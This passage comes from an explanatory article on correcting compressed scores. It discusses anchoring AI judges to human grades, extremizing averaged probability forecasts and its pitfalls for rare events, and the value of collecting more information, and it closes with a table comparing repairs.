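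Dividing by that slope overcorrects if the human grades contain errors. For the Brazilian essays, the earlier estimates were a measured slope of 0.39 and a real slope of about 0.56. The corrected slope would then be 0.56/0.39, or about 1.43, and the judge would exaggerate differences between essays by almost half. A second independent grade for each anchor essay avoids this, for the same reason that it helps to measure compression.

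Correcting compression also takes far more graded cases than correcting severity. Ten essays were enough to remove most of the Brazilian judges' severity. With 100 essays and a correlation of about 0.52, the 95% confidence interval for a slope of 0.39 runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.52. The factor needed to stretch the scores could therefore be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.8, even before allowing for errors in the human grades.

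Choosing more essays from the two ends of the scale would narrow that range. This doesn't distort the slope if the judge compresses evenly, but it does distort the other regression. Anyone who wants calibrated scores therefore needs a sample that resembles the essays the judge will grade.

### Extremizing probability forecasts

Averaging several people's probability forecasts tends to produce a forecast that is too close to 50%. *Extremizing* pushes it back out. A common formula turns a probability $p$ into

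$$\frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

which multiplies the log-odds by $a$. With $a = 1$ nothing changes, and larger values push the forecast toward 0% or 100%.

Suppose three forecasters start from even odds, each finds a separate piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all three pieces of evidence would be more confident. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so all three multiply them by about 12.7. The resulting probability is 93%, which matches the formula with $a = 3$.

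If the three had all read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right and 93% would be far too high. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurs and 0 if not), so lower is better. When events happen 70% of the time, forecasting 70% scores 0.21 and forecasting 93% scores 0.26. The extremized forecast does worse than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25.

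The right value of $a$ therefore depends on how much of their information the forecasters share, and people usually estimate it from past questions. It should be close to 1 for a panel of similar language models, which often repeat one another's mistakes, and exactly 1 for a single calibrated forecaster. Even a calibrated forecaster's predictions for events that happened will always average below 100%, and treating that as timidity would repeat the forecaster's dilemma.

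Pushing forecasts away from 50% can also move them in the wrong direction when an event is rare. Suppose a kind of accident has a 5% base rate, and three inspectors with separate evidence each put the risk at 20%. Each inspector's evidence raised the risk above the base rate, and combining it all properly gives a risk of about 85%. Extremizing with $a = 3$ gives 1.5%. The correction should push forecasts away from the base rate, not 50%, which matters a great deal when forecasting disasters.

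### Getting more information

All of the corrections so far use only information already in the scores or the training data. Some, such as averaging a judge's grades, recover information that careless scoring had discarded. Once that information is recovered, any further reduction in compression must worsen calibration.

New information has no such limit. In the worked example, suppose the missing information is just noise in a test, and the clinic repeats the test with independent errors.

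| | Original scores | Stretched by 1.22 | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression slope | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Typical error | 6.0 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Correlation with true values | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Average true value of cases scored 80 | 80 | 74.6 | 80 |

Stretching the scores and giving a second test reduce compression equally, but the second test also improves the ranking and keeps the scores calibrated. The property tax evidence is consistent with this. Smith and colleagues found that in counties where extra data significantly changed both accuracy and fairness, both nearly always improved.

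Collecting more data is expensive, so an assessor can't inspect every kitchen and a hospital can't scan everyone with a headache. The extra data may also add little new information, as in the many counties where Census data made no detectable difference.

It helps to collect the information only where it could change a decision. In the worked example, about 10% of patients score between 60 and 70. Of the patients truly at 80, 43% already score above the cutoff of 70, 54% fall in that band, and only 3% score lower. A clinic that gave everyone in that band a further test would reach almost all of the very sick patients it would otherwise miss. It would still need a good test, and a scorer with larger or less regular errors would leave more very sick patients below the band.

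| Repair | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the cutoff | Missed extreme cases, when the score only triggers a decision | More false alarms |
| Stretch scores to match the true spread | Part of the compression | Slightly larger errors and some loss of calibration |
| Stretch scores to a slope of 1 | All of the average compression | Much larger errors; high scores overstate the truth |
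| Penalize the covariance between errors and prices | Part of the average slope | About the same as a small stretch, plus retraining |
| Give extreme cases more weight in training | More of the slope, and some of its curvature | Larger log-price errors; strong versions undervalue some homes in between |
| Fit separate models by price segment | Possibly much of the slope, though the evidence is weak | Reliance on old assessments and a risk of overfitting |
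| Correct predictions with the true value, as in brain-age research | Age differences that distort comparisons between groups | Inflated accuracy figures; impossible when the true value is unknown |
| Estimate the true inputs (LatentNN) | Compression from noisy inputs | Requires known error sizes; predictions from noisy inputs have larger errors |
| Average a judge's grade distribution | Ties and lost distinctions | Needs access to probabilities; may not reduce compression |
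| Anchor a judge to human grades | Severity cheaply, compression with more effort | Many graded cases, ideally with two independent grades each |
| Extremize averaged forecasts | Underconfidence when forecasters have separate evidence | Overconfidence when they share evidence; can go the wrong way for rare events |
| Gather more information | Compression, ranking and accuracy, with calibration intact | Money, time and intrusion |
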